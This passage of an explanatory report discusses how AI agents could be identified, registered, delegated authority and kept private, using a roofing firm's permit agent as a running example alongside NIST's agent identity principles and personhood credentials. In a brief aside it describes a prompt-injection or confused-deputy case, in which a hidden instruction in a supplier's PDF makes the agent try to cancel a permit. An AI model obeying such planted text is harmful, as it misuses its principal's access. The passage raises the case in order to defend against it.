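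| Public ledger | Nobody who can pay the fee | Usually only the holder of the entry's key | Exploit a flaw that affects every entry |

### Domains, approved lists and open registries

The software company can buy a domain for a few dollars and publish its keys there the same afternoon, but so can a fraudster. This suits a new developer, but the permit office has to work out who is honest. An intruder who takes over the company's account with its domain registrar can point the domain to his own server, publish his own keys and sign requests as the company. If the company forgets to renew the domain, whoever buys it next inherits the company's good reputation unless sites notice the change.

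A break-in at a certificate authority is much worse because any authority that browsers trust can certify any domain. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which soon went bankrupt, and its customers had to get new certificates elsewhere. Chrome and some other browsers now require authorities to record certificates in public logs, where a domain's owner can spot a false one. A server that fetches an agent's keys may not check those logs.

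An approved list adds a judgement about behaviour, which a domain can't provide. If a network company has already reviewed an operator, the permit office doesn't have to. But the company's mistakes then affect many sites at once. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system crashed much of its network. Cloudflare says some sites stayed up but received a bot score of zero for every visitor, so those that blocked bots also blocked people. That was an accident, but an intruder with access to such a system could do something harder to notice, such as approving his own scraper.

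*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format that would let anybody publish a list of agents. It is an individual draft by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon, and it expires on 12 December 2026. An operator writes a short description of its agent, called a card, and usually puts it on its own website. The card for the roofer's agent could include the product's name, a contact address, the location of the agent's keys and the number of requests to expect per second. It could also indicate whether the agent acts at a user's request or crawls the web by itself. A registry is a text file of links to such cards. It could be stored in a public code repository, and the city could keep its own.

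The operator writes the card, so a site should treat most of it as unverified claims. For example, an operator can claim to obey robots.txt, the file where website owners list pages that bots should avoid, and then ignore it. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that people may list properties that aren't theirs, and they tell sites to verify any signatures. A valid signature doesn't show that an agent will keep to a limit of ten requests a second. Whoever runs the registry still has to decide which operators deserve to be listed.

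Removing an entry has no effect until sites learn about it. Suppose a registry deletes the software company at 10.00 because its agents have been flooding permit offices. A site that downloads the list once a day might admit the agents until the next morning. The draft therefore allows a registry to send signed notices to sites that request them. A site that gets a deletion notice should confirm it by downloading the full list, which also protects operators from notices sent by mistake.

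An intruder who can edit the registry can't sign as the companies listed in it, because they keep their own private keys. But he could delete a competitor's entry, or add a card that pairs a familiar name with his own keys, which would fool a permit office that showed its clerks only the name. The draft allows an entry to contain the whole card instead of a link, so he could put the fake card in the registry itself.

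Registry entries also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a webinar by the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity. Its list of risks includes identities that remain after an agent has shut down, and "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change but its level of trust doesn't. A registry might have approved the roofer's agent in January, when it only looked up inspection dates, and still list it in December, when it pays fees.

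### States, industry bodies and public ledgers

A state can confirm with legal authority that a roofing firm exists and who may represent it. It could issue a credential to the firm, which could then sign a delegation to its agent, so the state wouldn't have to register agents itself. But a foreign contractor might be unable to get the credential, and an unfriendly government could cancel a critic's credential. The critic could challenge the cancellation in court if the country has independent courts.

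In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of Estonia's government ID cards, which residents use to sign documents and log in to public services. The flaw made it feasible to work out private keys from public ones, and it affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. That November, Estonia suspended the affected cards' certificates until their holders updated them. The government found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. If agents had depended on those cards for their authority, the suspension would have stopped them too. National identity databases also occasionally suffer breaches, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

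Industry bodies more often write rules or audit issuers than issue identities themselves. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the identity company Vouched donated KYA-OS, its framework for agents, to the foundation in March. KYA-OS combines verifiable credentials with decentralized identifiers, which a holder controls with a key and which don't need a central register. An organisation can use these to check another organisation's agent without prior arrangement.

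KYA-OS has three levels. Level 1 works with existing login identifiers and level 2 adds support for revocation, so a permit office would need to know which level an agent meets. The foundation's director, Grace Rachmany, claims that centralized identity breaks down when agents work across organisations. Her claim seems too strong for identifying an operator, because Web Bot Auth can do that with ordinary domains. She has a better case for delegation, where the city may need evidence from a firm, a software company and a licensing board that share no login system.

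An industry body may also be reluctant to expel the companies it serves, as has happened with the body that oversees signed phone calls in the United States.

A public ledger is a shared record that many computers keep, under rules that make old entries very hard to change. No official can delete an agent from a ledger like the one AgentDID uses, whether it belongs to a dissident or a swindler. If the software company loses its only key, it may be unable to correct its own entry. The permit office would also still need someone to vouch for the company by signing a statement about who made the entry, because the ledger can only store such statements.

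The outside party could also choose which issuers to trust. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* describes a protocol that lets a website ask an agent for proof of a particular fact, such as its user's age or authority to sign for a company. The agent presents a credential and an authorization, and the website checks the issuer, the claim, the scope and the action. Any issuer that follows the protocol can take part. The permit office could ask for a contractor's licence and accept it only from the state board.

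Proof, the company that launched x401, also sells credentials that work with it. Its announcement includes the marketing claim that Proof's digital identity is the only legal credential that can secure everything a person signs or delegates to an agent. Even with an open protocol, one issuer could dominate if most websites accept only its credentials.

### Do approved lists give a few companies too much power?

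Suppose two programmers build a better permit agent than the one the roofing firm rents. If one city turns it away, they lose customers in that city. But if Cloudflare, which serves more than a fifth of all websites, leaves the agent off its list, the agent may have trouble on every site that relies on the list. Cloudflare also provides browsers for other companies' agents, so it may be judging its own competitors. A few network companies could decide who gets to build agents for a large part of the web.

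Approved lists leave the final decision to each website's owner, as their defenders can point out. But a small city's web administrator will probably keep the default settings and never find out which agents those settings blocked.

Open registries are a better answer. Guerreiro and colleagues would let an operator send its card directly to a website, which could add the card to its own list. The two programmers could approach the city directly, or persuade an association of building officials to publish a list. But they would still have to approach every city that didn't use the association's list. A common format makes it easier to compete with a dominant list, but a busy administrator may still choose whichever list everyone else uses.

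Getting rid of lists might not help newcomers either. A website that can't distinguish a useful agent from a scraper may block both, and a large company can negotiate an exception more easily than two programmers can.

The objection is strongest when sites shut out unlisted agents completely. If sites only slow these agents down, a new operator can build a reputation under its own domain and apply again later. Network companies could also publish their criteria, explain refusals, and let an outsider hear appeals. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities. Mozilla keeps that power but publishes its rules and discusses removals in public, so outsiders can see how it makes decisions.

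### What NIST has asked for so far

NIST has no plan to run a register of agents, but its work could influence what buyers and standards bodies expect from one. NIST (2026) published its concept paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues asked how agents differ from other software, which standards could identify them and what information an agent's identity should contain. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that they also asked whether an identity should persist or last for only one task. The choice affects privacy, because an identity that lasts for only one task can't be used to link a user's permit on Monday to their loan application on Friday.

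NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, described them at a conference that Biometric Update covered. He said NIST usually begins this kind of project when standards are more mature. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to make a more radical change. NIST has decided to include consumers' agents, although the concept paper concentrated on agents inside companies.

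On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles that he wrote with three colleagues. Biometric Update's account of them includes these requirements, shown here with the permit example:

| Requirement | In the permit case |
|---|---|
| An agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The city's records identify agent 61 separately from the office manager |
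| An investigator can trace the agent to whoever launched it | The records lead from agent 61 to the roofing firm |
| Access is minimal | The agent can open permit 4417 but no other permit |
| Access is temporary | Its token expires at 9.50 |
| Access is revocable | The office manager can cancel it at 9.42 |
| People take part when the stakes rise | She approves any fee above $120 herself |
| What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try | A hidden instruction may make it ask to cancel the permit, but can't give it permission |
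| Access decisions are deterministic, so the same request under the same rules gets the same answer | An ordinary program checks the permit number |
| The agent can't alter the record of its actions, and tampering leaves traces | Nobody can quietly change 14 boards to 40 afterwards |

NIST intends organisations to combine the principles according to risk. For example, its defence against a confused deputy attack combines delegation, minimal access, a separate policy and deterministic decisions. In this attack, somebody tricks a program into misusing its own legitimate access, as they might do to the roofer's agent through the supplier's PDF.

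The principles will guide demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems. NCCoE now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. The project still leaves open whom an outside party should trust. The software company could meet every requirement in the table with identities issued by its own server, and the city would still have to decide whether to trust that server.

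Tracing every agent to whoever launched it could also reveal a lot about the people who use agents. Industry coalitions told NIST that identity, delegation and the context of each transaction should be open to audit, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They worry that people will otherwise lose trust in buying and selling through agents. These records would help after a mistake, but data brokers would also want to buy them.

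### How a constant identifier links a firm's dealings

Suppose the roofing firm's agent does four jobs on 1 December and presents the same identifier, agent-61.software.example, to each service:

| Time | Service | What its records show about agent 61 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.40 | City permit office | It amended permit 4417 |
| 10.15 | Timber supplier | It asked to delay payment for 40 boards by 90 days |
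| 11.05 | Online lender | It asked for a $30,000 loan by Friday |
| 14.20 | Website for selling businesses | It asked for the value of a roofing firm with six employees |

Only the city knows the firm's name. If the city publishes its permit files, including the identifier of whoever filed each amendment, a data broker that buys the other three records can match the identifier, look up the permit, and conclude that the roofing firm is short of money and may be for sale. If the timber supplier buys that information, it may demand payment in advance.

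Once the city had connected the identifier to the firm's name, anyone with the other services' records could do the same, even though none of those services had to collect the name. If an agent uses 20 services, 190 pairs of them could compare records this way.

The harm may be greater for an individual. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests can reveal what someone wants to do, under what constraints, and which decisions they are willing to hand over. In her example, an agent looks for a flight that suits a traveller's medical condition, stays within their budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites the traveller visited would reveal much less.

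If the software company uses a separate key for each contractor's agent, the city can block one agent without blocking the rest, but every service also gets a constant label for each contractor. Guerreiro and colleagues' June draft still has only a placeholder for most of its privacy section. In the part they have written, they tell registry operators to protect records of who downloads their lists, which does little for the people whose agents are on those lists.

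### Revealing less to each service

Selective disclosure lets an agent reveal some facts in a credential and hide the others. A common method uses hashes:

1. The state licensing board writes down facts about the firm, including its name, its trade, the licence's expiry date and the owner's home address.
2. The board adds a different random string to each fact and hashes each combination.
3. It signs the list of hashes, then gives the firm the signed list, the facts and the random strings.
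4. The agent sends the timber supplier the signed list, along with only the trade, the expiry date and the two matching random strings.
5. The supplier hashes what it received, finds both results on the list and checks the board's signature.

The supplier learns that a licensed roofer wants the boards, but not which roofer. The random strings prevent the supplier from working out the hidden facts by hashing every likely answer.

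This method hides facts, but the supplier and the lender could still recognise the firm by its hashes, because the signed list is the same each time the agent uses it. To prevent this, the board could issue a batch of single-use credentials, or the agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid signature from the board without revealing the signature. Proof advertises both selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs with x401, including a way to show that someone is allowed to represent an organisation without revealing their complete identity record.

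The supplier gives up some accountability in return. If it delivers on credit to an unnamed licensed roofer who never pays, it doesn't know whom to sue. It could accept the anonymous proof from customers who pay in advance and require a name from those who buy on credit. Revocation is also harder to check, because the supplier often needs a number that identifies the licence to find out whether the licensing board has cancelled it. Licences that expire every day would make this check unnecessary, but the agent would have to fetch a new one each morning.

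The software company could instead give each service a different identifier for the firm, computed as a keyed hash of the firm's account number and the service's domain. The city might always see `f83a` and the supplier `09cd`. Both could recognise a returning customer, but neither could work out the other's identifier without the software company's secret key. OpenID Connect already offers something similar for people's logins.

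The drawback is that services can no longer warn each other. If the agent floods the city's website, the city can block `f83a`, but the county sees a different identifier and has to discover the problem for itself. The city could complain to the software company, which can connect all the identifiers and stop the agent everywhere. This works if the company is honest and responds to complaints. But the company then holds a complete record of the firm's dealings, which an intruder could steal or a court could demand.

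Separate identifiers also don't stop the city and the supplier from matching other information, such as a card number or telephone number that the agent gives to both. The firm would need different payment details for each service too, and the supplier would still have to know where to deliver the boards.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

A permit office could limit each account to two inspection slots to stop fifty copies of one agent from booking them all, but one person might open 25 accounts. To limit each person instead, the office needs to know whether accounts belong to the same person, though it doesn't necessarily need that person's name.

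Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who she is. An issuer gives each person at most one, and services can't use it to link her activities. One way to build it works like this:

1. The office manager visits an issuer, which checks that she is a person and that she hasn't already received a credential.
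2. Her phone creates a pair of keys, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of all its holders' keys.
3. When her agent wants an inspection slot, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the private key for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which.
4. The phone also computes a pseudonym from her private key and the city's domain, and proves that it did so correctly.

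The city would always receive the same pseudonym for her, so all fifty copies of her agent would share the limit of two slots. The county would receive a different pseudonym. Even if the issuer and both offices compared their records, the credential itself wouldn't let them connect the two pseudonyms to each other or to her.

This provides less accountability than separate identifiers from the software company. If the agent commits a fraud, the city can block the pseudonym, but the issuer has no way to find the name behind it, even under a court order. The office manager's credential also doesn't show that she works for the roofing firm or that the firm has a licence. For permit 4417, the city would need separate evidence of both.

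The limit of one credential per person holds only within one issuer. If the city accepts five issuers, someone who gets a credential from each can book ten slots. Accepting only one issuer would fix this, but that issuer could then exclude people from the service, as an approved list can exclude agents. People may also sell or lend their credentials. A resident who wanted to file 3,000 objections under a limit of ten per person would need 300 credentials, so the cost would depend on how much other people charged for theirs.

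A compromised issuer could add 10,000 invented people to its list unnoticed, and each false entry could be used to produce a valid proof. The method hides which key made a request, so the city couldn't trace suspicious pseudonyms to the false entries. An auditor would have to check the list against the issuer's enrolment records, and those records would need protection because they contain people's names.

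The credential also doesn't show that a person is present. If the agent can use the office manager's phone, it can use her credential while she is asleep. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, makes a similar point about passkeys and passwords. His company has released open-source software called HAPS that can require evidence such as a live face before an agent takes an important action. A live face is better evidence that someone approved the action, but checking it involves collecting biometric data, and it doesn't prove that she read the form.

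The permit office can ask for different evidence for different requests. An agent that asks about opening hours doesn't need to identify anyone. One that books an inspection could present a personhood credential. An agent that amends permit 4417 should name the roofing firm, because the city may need to find the firm if the roof leaks.
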